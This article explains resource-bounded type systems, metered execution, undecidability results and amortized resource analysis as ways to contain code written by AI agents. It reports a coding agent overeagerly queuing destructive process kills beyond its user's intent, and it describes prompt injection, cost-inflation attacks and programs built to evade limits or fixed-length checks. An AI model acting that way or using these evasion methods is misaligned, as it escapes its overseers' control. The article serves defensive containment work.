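# Resource-bounded type systems and metered execution for containing code written by AI agents

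## What does limiting a program's resources mean?

Resource-bounded type systems and metered execution are two ways to limit the resources a computer program may use. A resource-bounded type system checks the program's text before it runs to establish that it will stay under some number of steps or bytes. Metered execution counts what the program uses as it runs and stops it when the budget runs out. Both ideas are older than today's AI systems, but they matter for AI safety because AI agents (language models that act through software tools) now write programs that run immediately, often before anyone has read the code.

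A resource bound can be a plain number, such as ten million steps, or a function of the input, such as ten steps per record.

### How an agent's code gets run

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes and times the loop in which coding agents work. The model reasons about the state of its task and requests a tool call with specific arguments. The software around the model parses the request, starts a process inside a sandboxed container (an isolated environment with its own files), collects the output and returns it to the model, which picks the next step. Across 144 software engineering tasks, shell commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds, file reads and edits took under half a second, and a whole task took 5 to 11 minutes. At that pace, an agent can write, run and revise a program several times before a human reviewer finishes reviewing the first version.

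Hosted services run the same loop out of the customer's sight. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation describes a sandbox in which a Claude model decides whether code would help, writes it, runs it on Anthropic's servers and receives the result within the same request. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* describes a similar tool for Google's models. That tool cancels any program still running after 30 seconds.

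Agents write programs partly because the model then has less to read than if it called tools one at a time. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a post about a standard for connecting agents to outside systems, an agent filters a 10,000-row spreadsheet in code, so the model reads five rows instead of all 10,000. The post warns that running such code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring.

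Human approval is a weak safeguard in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for a replacement, an AI classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline over a session still looks like ordinary fatigue.

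To provide protection, a classifier has to judge each action correctly. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) contrasts classifiers with sandboxes, whose protection does not depend on any model's judgment. Resource limits are like sandboxes in this respect.

### Types and soundness

A type is a label for a set of values, such as numbers, pieces of text or lists of dates. A type system is a set of rules for giving types to the parts of a program, together with a checker that rejects any program that breaks the rules, for instance by dividing a number by a name. The textbook chapter *Safety and Soundness* treats type checking as a way to predict what a program will do. If the checker gives an expression the type Number, running the expression should produce a number. The checker uses only the program's text and checks each piece of code once, however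 many times that piece would execute in a run. It always finishes, even on a program that may run forever.

A type checker is sound if it never accepts an unsafe program. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues trace the idea to Robin Milner's 1978 work in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (2024). The usual proof today has two parts. "Progress" means that a well-typed program either has finished or can take a well-defined next step. "Preservation" means that the program is still well typed after that step. Applying the two in turn shows that a well-typed program never reaches a state where its next step is undefined.

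None of this limits how many steps there are. A program that loops forever can be perfectly well typed. To limit consumption, the types have to carry costs as well. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, separate three quantities: the budget *r* that somebody allots, the bound *b* that the typing rules compute, and the actual cost *k* of a run. The aim is

*k* ≤ *b* ≤ *r*.

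The rules add up the resources used by successive parts of a program, and where the program branches, they count the branch that uses more. Suppose a test takes 1 step and leads to a branch of either 10 steps or 400. The bound is 401 steps, so a checker with a budget of 300 rejects the program, even if every real run would take the shorter branch and finish in 11 steps.

A type system can claim sound resource bounds and still get them wrong. Mannucci and Thuro state their cost theorem only for programs without recursion, which leaves out most of the loops that make resource use hard to predict. Even for those programs, the rules as printed can give a bound that is too low. When a function is passed to other code, they count its resource use only once, however often that code calls it. If each call uses one unit, and a function that makes one call of its own is passed to code that calls it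 twice, the rules give a bound of 4, but the run uses 5. The usual fix is to include the resource use of each call in the function's type.

### A program that compares every pair

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some customer records. The agent writes a program that reads *n* records, removes duplicates by comparing every pair, and posts a summary to an outside service. The program compares the first record with the *n* − 1 others, the second with the *n* − 2 that remain, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons.

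| Records | Comparisons | Time at 10⁸ comparisons a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 5 milliseconds |
| 1,000,000 | about 5 × 10¹¹ | about 83 minutes |

The program does a million times as much work when the file has a thousand times as many records. An agent that tested it on the small file would have noticed nothing wrong.

A static bound is a resource bound established from the program's text before it runs. Here it is the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The host, meaning the system that runs the program, can put in the number of records and decide whether to start the program. This is called an admission check. With a ceiling of 10⁹ comparisons, the host admits files of up to 44,721 records and rejects larger ones without running any comparisons. Getting the formula is the hard part, because no checker can work out the exact resource use of every possible program.

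Metering means counting the resources a program uses as it runs and stopping it when it has used up its budget. It needs no formula and works on code that nobody understands. Given the million records and the same ceiling, a metering host stops the program after ten seconds, 0.2% of the way through. The computing time is wasted, and the program produces no summary. Blockchains meter programs in units called gas, and runtimes for WebAssembly, a portable format for sandboxed code, can do it with a counter called fuel.

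A timeout is a cruder limit, because the amount of work a program can do before it expires depends on the machine. At 10⁸ comparisons a second, an optimistic speed for Python, Google's 30-second timeout would cover about 77,000 records. Some Python code in Anthropic's sandbox runs under a 90-second timeout, which would cover about 134,000 records.

Static bounds and step counters both depend on a cost model, which assigns a number of units to each operation. The arithmetic above uses a simple one that counts each comparison as one unit and everything else as zero.

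### Compute, memory and effects

A program's compute use is measured as a total because steps already taken can't be given back. Programs can release memory, however, so whether a machine has enough depends on peak use. In one run that Zheng and colleagues measured, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. In one of their examples, Mannucci and Thuro add up the memory used by successive steps, which gives a safe bound but overstates the needs of a program that frees memory as it runs.

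Running time and memory use can also grow at different rates. If each record takes a kilobyte, the agent's program holds about a megabyte in memory for the small file and a gigabyte for the large one. A memory cap of several gigabytes would not stop the 83-minute run.

Effects are everything a program does besides computing its result, such as writing a file or sending a message. The agent's program has one effect that matters, which is posting the summary to the outside service. It does this once whether there are a thousand records or a million, and the post uses almost no compute. If the summary contains customers' private details, the post is also the most harmful thing the program does, and limiting the number of posts does little to prevent that harm. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that rate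 limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that gives agents budgets for calls, bytes and processor time. These budgets limit how much permitted work may run, but permission has to be granted separately. Correcting the accounts later cannot undo an effect that has already reached the outside world.

So a limit on effects must specify which effects a program may have, as well as how many. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) lists control over files, the network and host functions among a sandbox's requirements, along with caps on processor time and memory. A program's request to a host function is called a host call, and most effects happen through host calls.

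### Mistakes, manipulation and intent

The pairwise comparison is an honest mistake, and agents make worse ones. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports on small models asked to write inputs that crash faulty software. In a preliminary run, the smallest model entered a loop that filled the writable disk, and the researchers then capped how much a run could write. Mistakes can also take little computation to execute. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic writes that in some other incidents the model was overeager and took initiative its user had not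 intended.

In other cases the program follows hostile text that the agent has read, an attack known as prompt injection. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who want to run up the bill. They cannot touch the host, but they can plant text in documents, database records, tool outputs and error messages. Padding makes every later step more expensive because the model has to reread it, and false errors cause repeated, pointless retries. Chen and colleagues cite a measurement of costs per query up to 658 times higher. The attack can succeed even when the agent finishes its task, because the harm is the wasted spending. In the running example, a line hidden in one customer's record might tell the agent to post the raw records instead of the summary.

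The hardest case is a program written to defeat the limit, whether the agent or the person instructing it intends this. The program's author might move the comparisons into an operation that the cost model does not count, or leave a background process running after the main program exits. A limit that fails on only one program in a million may be worthless against an author who can search for that program, even though it would stop nearly every mistake.

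### Five tests

Five questions apply to any method of limiting a program, static or metered.

1. **Is the bound sound?** No accepted program may exceed its bound under the cost model. For a meter, this means that every run stops at the budget. One counterexample is enough to fail, as with the bound of 4 and the cost of 5.

2. **Does the cost model count everything that costs?** The formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 charges the same for comparing two surnames as for comparing two ten-megabyte documents. García-Carrasco and colleagues capped the bytes that a run could write but left it free to submit any number of candidate inputs to the server that tested them.

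3. **Is the trusted base intact?** The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold: the checker, compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the host or found a way past the gateway that counts the agent's calls. Proofs about types have their own version of the problem. Most "safe" languages include features that switch the checks off, and as Timany and colleagues point out, the standard soundness theorem does not cover programs that use them.

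4. **Do limits on single runs add up to a limit on many runs?** With a budget of 10⁹ comparisons per run, 500 runs are enough to finish the million-record job. Agents repeat themselves even when nobody is attacking. Zheng and colleagues found the same test command three or more times in a row in 85% of one model's tasks and 97% of another's, and one streak reached 56. Chen and colleagues therefore issue each subtask's budget only once and make recovery attempts draw on a shared pool that never refills. In *Agent libOS*, a charge to one process also counts against every process above it.

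5. **How many useful programs does the method refuse?** A budget of zero steps would pass the other four tests. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled their benchmark's usual time cap from 3,600 to 7,200 seconds because the shorter one cut off the slowest models disproportionately. Even a single agent is hard to budget for. When Zheng and colleagues gave one the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, so a cap of 300 seconds, comfortable for two of the runs, would have killed the other.

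## Can a checker know in advance what a program will use?

No checker can work out in advance what every program will use, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved this in 1936.

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program, G, that takes a program's text and runs the checker on that program, with the same text as its input. If the checker outputs "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If it outputs "runs forever", G stops.
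3. Run G on its own text. If the checker outputs "halts", G loops. If it outputs "runs forever", G stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it applies to a large language model as well as a hand-written algorithm. Anyone can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no general method can confirm that a program never halts.

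In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on a program's results, and some programs have it and others lack it, no checker can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. The proof starts with a program *q* that has the property and assumes that a program that never returns anything lacks it. (In the opposite case, the roles are swapped.) For any machine M and input *w*, one can write a program that first runs M on *w* and then, if M stops, behaves like *q*. This program has the property exactly when M halts on *w*, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. A checker can still easily answer questions about a program's text, such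 as whether it contains a loop.

Rice's theorem does not cover running time, because two programs can compute the same result in very different numbers of steps. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) covers running time for a standard mathematical model of a computer. Let *T*(*n*) be a limit on the steps a program may take on inputs of length *n*. If *T*(*n*) is at least *n* + 1 for every *n*, no algorithm can tell which programs always keep to the limit. Such an algorithm exists only for limits so tight that, at some length, a program does not have time to read its whole input and stop.

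The proof builds a program around an arbitrary machine H. On an input of length *n*, the program runs H for *n* + 1 steps and then stops, unless H halts sooner, in which case the program loops forever. It keeps to the limit on every input exactly when H never halts. If H halts after a billion steps, for example, the program keeps to the limit on every input of fewer than a billion characters and loops forever on all others. Gajser also shows that no algorithm can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the input's length.

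All of this concerns a program's behaviour on every input. On one particular file, the host can always decide whether an agent's program exceeds 10⁹ comparisons, because it can run the program and count them.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting argument to containing AI. They suppose there is a function that decides whether running a given program on given data will harm humans, and a controller that blocks the program only if it will. They then write a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary machine in isolation and does something harmful once the machine stops. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when the machine halts, so the function would solve the halting problem.

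The construction works for any forbidden action. Suppose the customer-records program carries out some long calculation and then posts the raw records. It breaks the rule "never post the raw records" if and only if the calculation ends. So no checker can accept all the programs that keep this rule and reject all the others.

CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, published the main objection within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a procedure that works on arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that checkable programs are too restricted for a superintelligence, which would have to run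 arbitrary programs with the state of the world as input. CSER replies that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop the same idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They propose assembling AI systems from proven parts and forcing them to halt, so that a separate function can judge each output before release.

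Today's coding agents are closer to the assumption that Alfonseca and colleagues made, because an agent with a Python interpreter can run any program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that a list of approved tools stops giving protection once it includes an interpreter, because a dangerous program can then arrive as data. The host also has to check programs it did not write, so it cannot count on the author having tried to make them easy to check.

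A better reason to doubt that the theorem rules out containment is its strict definition of the term. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking harmful programs *and allowing all the others*. Without the second requirement the problem is trivial, since a controller can refuse everything. But a gatekeeper, the system that performs the admission check, may refuse any program it cannot judge. Because of undecidability, it will then refuse some harmless programs, and its usefulness depends on how many.

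For ordinary code, the number of programs left undecided can be small. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) had language models predict which of 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition always stop. In that competition, a correct "always stops" earns 2 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and answering "always stops" for a program that can run forever loses 32. The researchers drew ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless the definite answers all agreed. Under this rule, GPT-5, a 2025 model, left 3% of the programs undecided and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 8%. Only one specialised tool scored higher than either model. But when the two models correctly predicted that a program could run forever, they gave a valid description of the endless run only about 41% of the time, so a checker that needs proof would have to discard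 most of those correct answers.

### What watching a program can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) determines which verdicts a gatekeeper can back with evidence. The gatekeeper may read the code and has no time limit, but every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. A set of programs is "confirmable" if some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms a non-member, though it may search forever on a non-member.

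Pérez-Acle considers three rules. A prohibition forbids some action. Confidentiality requires the program's public output to be the same whichever of two values a secret has. Response requires an eventual answer to every request.

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

Watching a program run will reveal any breach of a prohibition. The number of steps before the forbidden action serves as a certificate, because anyone can rerun the program to that point and check. No number of harmless steps certifies compliance in the same way, because the next step could be the forbidden one. Some compliant programs can still be proved compliant, but no system can provide a certificate for every one. Such a system could also confirm, for every calculation that never ends, that it never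 ends, and Turing's argument rules that out.

Even a violation of confidentiality can remain uncertain. If one run has published a line and the other has not, the program may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slower. For response, a missing answer may still come, and answering a thousand requests doesn't guarantee that the program will answer the next one.

A general theorem underlies all three cases. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category of visible behaviour exactly when some finite record of events, from a list that a machine can generate, is enough to establish it. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is a rule of this kind, because nothing the program does later can undo it. A resource bound that must hold on every input is not, because no number of runs under the limit proves compliance, although a single run over it proves a violation.

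Even a short, readable program can be impossible, for now, to prove safe. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle lists that conjecture as open. The program passed all tests of up to a million steps. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but one could write a similar program for any other unsolved problem of the same form.

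Adding more rules does not close the gap either. For any sound set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rules fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A standard theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text. If the rules certified this program, it would perform the forbidden action, so they would have certified an unsafe program. Sound rules therefore never certify it, so it never performs the action and is safe. The program consists of the checker plus a wrapper whose length hardly depends on the checker. For four working certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters.

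### What a time budget changes

If every program has a budget of *T* steps and we consider only what it does within them, all the questions become decidable (for response, with a fixed number of requests), because the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps and see what happens. A checker that got the answer sooner by reading the code would be more useful, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do so correctly for every program. The proof uses a program called *d*_T, which works as follows.

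1. It obtains its own text and runs the checker on it with budget *T*, doing nothing visible meanwhile.
2. If the checker outputs "permitted", *d*_T performs the forbidden action.
3. If the checker outputs "forbidden", *d*_T stops without doing anything.

Suppose the checker finishes early enough for *d*_T to act within its budget. "Permitted" is then wrong, because *d*_T goes on to perform the forbidden action. "Forbidden" is wrong too, because *d*_T does nothing. A checker can be right about *d*_T only by taking so long that the budget runs out before *d*_T can act. On ordinary computer models this means that the time *t* the checker spends on *d*_T must satisfy

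*c*(*t* + ℓ) ≥ *T* − *c*₀.

Here *c* is the slowdown from running the checker inside another program, *c*₀ is the few steps needed to act, and ℓ is the length of the checker's input, which grows only logarithmically with *T*. With a budget of 10⁹ steps and a tenfold slowdown, the checker has to run for about 100 million steps on this one program.

In the worst case, then, an always-correct check takes as much time, up to a constant factor, as running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action when the program attempts it. A faster checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. The theorem does not establish how often this must happen, and it does not limit the checker's average speed.

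Real computers have finite memory, which also makes every question decidable in principle, but a program can have far too many states to check. A program with just 40 bytes of memory has 2³²⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁶, and could run for that many steps before it had to repeat one. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for whole agents. Limits on context, stored values and running time make safety decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so researchers believe it has no efficient general solution.

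A verdict also holds only for the budget used in the check. A program that idles for *T* steps and then performs the forbidden action is safe under a budget of *T* but unsafe under a budget of 2*T*. A host that raises its limits therefore has to check every program again.

### Random programs and hostile ones

The theorems guarantee that hard programs exist, but not that anyone will encounter one. To measure how common they are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they would eventually perform the forbidden action. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed that action by then.

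| Test length in steps | Unsafe programs wrongly permitted |
|---|---|
| 8 | from 0% of the shortest programs to 30.2% of the longest |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in all |
| 128 to 4,096 | none |

Most unsafe programs committed a violation almost immediately, with a median first violation between steps 2 and 6. Longer programs could run for longer before their first violation, so no fixed test length is safe for programs of every size.

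The confidentiality test made one kind of error that longer testing did not eliminate. At every test length from 64 steps up, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. The wrongly rejected programs that Pérez-Acle traced all published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

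Pérez-Acle also tested each checker on a program written to defeat it, building *d*_T for eight checkers at eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole budget was right at all eight budgets. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated for half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", meaning that random programs seldom trigger it but a program built against a particular checker always does.

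Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, proves that every checker that may output "I don't know" has infinitely many cases it cannot settle. For any single case, though, some checker gives the right answer, because someone can always add that answer to a checker. Whether a program is hard to check therefore depends on the checker, and an attacker who knows the checker can try to write a program it cannot settle.

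The share of programs that are hard cases depends heavily on how one counts. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) shows that, for one common machine model, an algorithm can decide halting for a share of programs that approaches 100% as programs grow. This is because nearly every random program quickly runs the machine's reading head off the end of its tape. Valmari shows that in many other settings the share of hard cases does not shrink to zero. None of these populations resembles the code that agents write, and Pérez-Acle does not claim that the 1.6% carries over to it.

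Honest mistakes may also be harder to catch than random programs suggest. The pairwise comparison in the customer-records program would pass a test on a small file, even though nobody designed it to evade one.

A hostile author doesn't need a program as elaborate as *d*_T, which has to contain a working copy of the checker. That would be awkward if the checker were a large language model. A countdown is enough to defeat a test of fixed length. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number *d* and performs the forbidden action at step 2*d* + 3. With *d* = 2,047, it acts at step 4,097, one step after a 4,096-step test ends. The trick fails if the test covers the whole budget and the host stops the program when the budget runs out.

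### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Let *P* be the set of programs that obey the rule, and let *O* be the programs within *P* that the gatekeeper has an obligation to admit. It needs a set *A* of programs to admit such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

In words, *A* contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet both duties exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, *A* only has to be confirmable. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, *O* equals *P*, so *A* must also equal *P*, and *P* is undecidable for each of the three rules above.

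So the host has to make a narrower promise. For the customer-records task, it might promise to admit any program that calls only approved operations with known resource use and whose loops each go once through a list of known length, nested at most two deep. A checker can verify these conditions from the program's text. The pairwise comparison qualifies, and the structure of its loops gives a bound of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. The promise doesn't cover a program that keeps merging records until nothing changes, even if that program would finish sooner.

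Existing systems make similar trade-offs. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel rejects any program it cannot prove safe, and proof-carrying code requires the author to supply the proof. Blockchains with gas budgets stop a program when its budget runs out, so they don't need to determine whether it would finish without a limit.

Checking programs against a simple list of forbidden actions can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle enumerated every possible model of a tiny machine and admitted only those with no forbidden action anywhere, reachable or not. This rule never admitted an unsafe model, but it accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. For a similar confidentiality rule, which admitted only models that published nothing, the acceptance rate fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful analysis recovers much of the loss on simple code. Among all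 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle's sound methods certified 98.2% for safety and made no errors.

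## How can a type state a bound on time or memory?

A type can state a resource bound by attaching an allowance, called potential, to the data a program receives. For example, if a list comes with two units of time or memory per element, and the program can run using only those units, then it uses at most twice as many units as the list has elements. Automatic amortized resource analysis (AARA) is a family of type systems that infer these allowances without help from the programmer. AARA can handle recursive programs as well as the simple nested loops that the host is guaranteed to accept.

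### Paying in advance

AARA automates a pencil-and-paper technique, the potential method, which Robert Tarjan described in 1985. It suits operations that are usually cheap and occasionally expensive.

A queue can be built from two lists. New items go onto the back list, and removals come off the front list. When the front list is empty, the program first moves every item over from the back list, one at a time. If inserting, moving and removing an item take one step each, the first removal after 1,000 insertions takes 1,001 steps. Inserting and removing all 1,000 items takes only 3,000 steps, because each item moves only once. Counting 1,001 steps for every removal would give a total of about a million.

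The better figure comes from using a potential Φ, equal to the number of items on the back list. An operation's amortized cost is its actual cost plus the change in Φ.

- An insertion costs 1 and raises Φ by 1, so its amortized cost is 2.
- A removal that moves *k* items costs 1 + *k* and lowers Φ by *k*, so its amortized cost is 1.

The queue starts empty and Φ is never negative, so the total actual cost can't exceed the total amortized cost. The amortized cost of each insertion includes one later move. For 1,000 insertions and 1,000 removals, the bound is 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000.

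Tarjan's method allows any function from the program's state to a number, and a person has to find one that works. AARA considers only functions that a type can express. *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022) explains that this restriction reduces the search to solving a set of linear inequalities.

### Lists that carry an allowance

The type L^q(A) describes a list with elements of type A that carries *q* units for each element. If the list has *n* elements, its potential is

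Φ = *q* × *n* + the potential of the elements themselves.

The elements can also be lists. A value of type L^2(L^1(number)) carries two units for each inner list and one for each number, so three inner lists of four numbers each carry 2 × 3 + 1 × 12 = 18 units. The annotations and units exist only during the analysis, so they do not slow the program down.

A function type, written A —(q/q′)→ B, has two more numbers. A call needs *q* units in addition to the potential of its argument. When the call returns, *q*′ units are left in addition to the potential of the result.

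Adding an element to a list of type L^p(A) uses the resources that the cost model assigns to that operation and sets aside another *p* units. Taking the first element off the list makes those *p* units available again. If a program uses the same list in two places, the rules divide the units between them, so a list with three units per element can serve as one list with two and another with one. Otherwise the program could use the same unit twice.

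Functions need a stricter rule because a program can call them any number of times. A function may not hold units of its own, and every call has to supply the units it needs. This avoids the error in Mannucci and Thuro's rules, which counted a function's resource use only once when it was called twice.

One rule covers the expression "let x = e₁ in e₂", which runs e₁, names its result x, and then runs e₂.

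If Γ₁ ⊢(q/q′) e₁ : A and Γ₂, x : A ⊢(q′/q″) e₂ : B,

then Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢(q/q″) let x = e₁ in e₂ : B.

Γ₁ and Γ₂ list the variables that e₁ and e₂ use, with their annotated types. The numbers in brackets are the units available before and after evaluation. If e₁ starts with 10 units and leaves 6, then e₂ starts with 6.

The let rule also works for memory, because it passes what is left after one step to the next. Suppose two successive steps each take 1,000 MB and release it when they finish. The second step can reuse the memory that the first released, so the bound for the two together is 1,000 MB instead of 2,000 MB.

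### Finding the numbers

A function that appends one list to another shows how the analysis finds the annotations. If the first list is empty, the function returns the second. Otherwise it takes off the first element, joins the rest to the front of the second list, and puts the element back on the front of the result. The cost model counts one unit for each element put onto a list and nothing for anything else.

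The analysis begins with ordinary type inference, which establishes that the function takes two lists and returns a third. It then puts an unknown wherever a number belongs:

append : L^p(A) × L^r(A) —(q/q′)→ L^s(A).

Going through the code with the typing rules produces conditions on the unknowns.

1. If the first list is empty, the second list becomes the result, so *r* = *s*. Nothing else happens, so *q* ≥ *q*′.
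2. If it is not empty, taking off the first element releases *p* units, which makes *q* + *p*.
3. The recursive call takes *q* units and returns *q*′, which leaves *p* + *q*′.
4. Putting the element back costs 1 unit and sets aside *s*, and *q*′ units must still be left at the end. So *p* + *q*′ ≥ 1 + *s* + *q*′, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1 + *s*.

All the conditions are linear, meaning that no unknown is multiplied by another, so a standard linear programming solver can find values that meet them while keeping the initial potential as small as possible. If nothing later in the program needs units on the result, the solver sets *p* to 1 and everything else to 0. Appending a list of three elements to a list of four then uses at most 3 units, one for each copied element.

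If a later step needs one unit for each element of the result, the solver sets *s* and *r* to 1 and *p* to 2. The inputs now carry 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 units. The function uses 3, which leaves one for each of the seven elements of the result. This is how AARA combines the bounds of separate functions into a bound for a whole program.

A function can have many valid types, and some give better bounds than others. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) uses the example of sqdist, which computes the squared distance between two points. It goes through two lists of coordinates together and raises an error if one runs out first. Each step uses one unit, so lists of 3 and 5 elements take 3 units. Here are three of its valid types.

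| Units per element of the first list | Units per element of the second list | Extra units before and after | Bound for lists of 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 and 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |

A type for sqdist is valid whenever the two allowances add up to at least 1 and no more extra units come out than go in. Type inference keeps all of these types, and the solver picks one for each call site. No type in the system can express the exact cost, which is the length of the shorter list. When Chu and colleagues ran two AARA tools on sqdist, one gave the length of the first list as the bound and the other gave the length of the second. Both bounds are sound, so a host that has both can use the smaller.

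### Comparing every pair

A fixed allowance per element can't pay for the customer-records program, because each record needs more comparisons as the file grows. The program needs quadratic potential. The list type now carries two numbers, (*q*₁, *q*₂), and the potential of a list of *n* elements is

Φ = *q*₁ × *n* + *q*₂ × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The first number is still the number of units assigned to each element, and the second is the number assigned to each pair. When the program removes the first element, *q*₁ units become available and the annotation on the rest of the list changes to (*q*₁ + *q*₂, *q*₂). The total stays the same because the first element belonged to *n* − 1 pairs, and the units for those pairs move to the *n* − 1 remaining elements.

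With one unit per comparison, a file of 10 records works out as follows.

1. The list starts with the annotation (0, 1), so it carries 10 × 9/2 = 45 units.
2. The program takes off the first record. The other nine now have the annotation (1, 1) and carry 9 + 36 = 45 units.
3. The program uses those nine records twice, so the rules split the annotation into (1, 0) and (0, 1).
4. The (1, 0) share holds 9 units, which pay for comparing the first record with each of the others.
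5. The (0, 1) share holds 36 units, which is exactly what the same procedure needs for nine records.

The bound is therefore *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the formula the host's admission check used. Hoffmann and Jost derive the same expression for a function that has the same structure and joins all the tails of a list.

The updated annotation only adds unknowns together, so the conditions remain linear even though the bound is quadratic. Using *n*(*n* − 1)/2 instead of *n*² avoids negative numbers, because the same formula written in powers of *n* is *n*²/2 − *n*/2, and the −*n*/2 would be a negative allowance. Cubic and higher bounds use the number of triples, quadruples and so on.

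Some bounds depend on two sizes. If the agent compared each of *n* new records with each of *m* old ones, it would make *n* × *m* comparisons, and bounding that number needs an annotation covering both lists together. According to Hoffmann and Jost, the analysis without such joint annotations finds a linear bound for appending lists and a quadratic bound for sorting with quicksort, but no bound for a program that appends two lists and sorts the result.

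### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Suppose the rules give an expression a type that starts with *q* units and ends with *q*′. Let Φ_in be the potential of the inputs and Φ_out the potential of the result. Suppose also that the actual run needs at least *p* units to get to the end and has *p*′ left when it gets there. The soundness theorem then guarantees that

Φ_in + *q* ≥ *p*, and

(Φ_in + *q*) − (Φ_out + *q*′) ≥ *p* − *p*′.

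The first line covers peak use, which matters for memory, and the second covers net use. In the second append example, the inputs carried 10 units and the result carried 7, so the append used 3.

Chu and colleagues prove soundness with progress and preservation, the two steps of the usual proof for ordinary types. Their theorems concern an abstract machine that tracks the remaining units and cannot execute a charge larger than the number left. Preservation means that after every step, the remaining units are enough for the rest of the program. Progress means that the machine never gets stuck before the program ends, so it never runs out of units.

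The theorem is about this abstract machine, and Hoffmann and Jost point out that someone must still check that its charges match actual resource use. Most AARA systems express charges as ticks, which are instructions that add a fixed number to the total resource use and do nothing else. A tick can stand for a function call, a memory cell or a processor cycle. Chu and colleagues count function calls and runs of error-handling code. In a functional language, where programs repeat work by calling functions, that count matches running time up to a constant factor.

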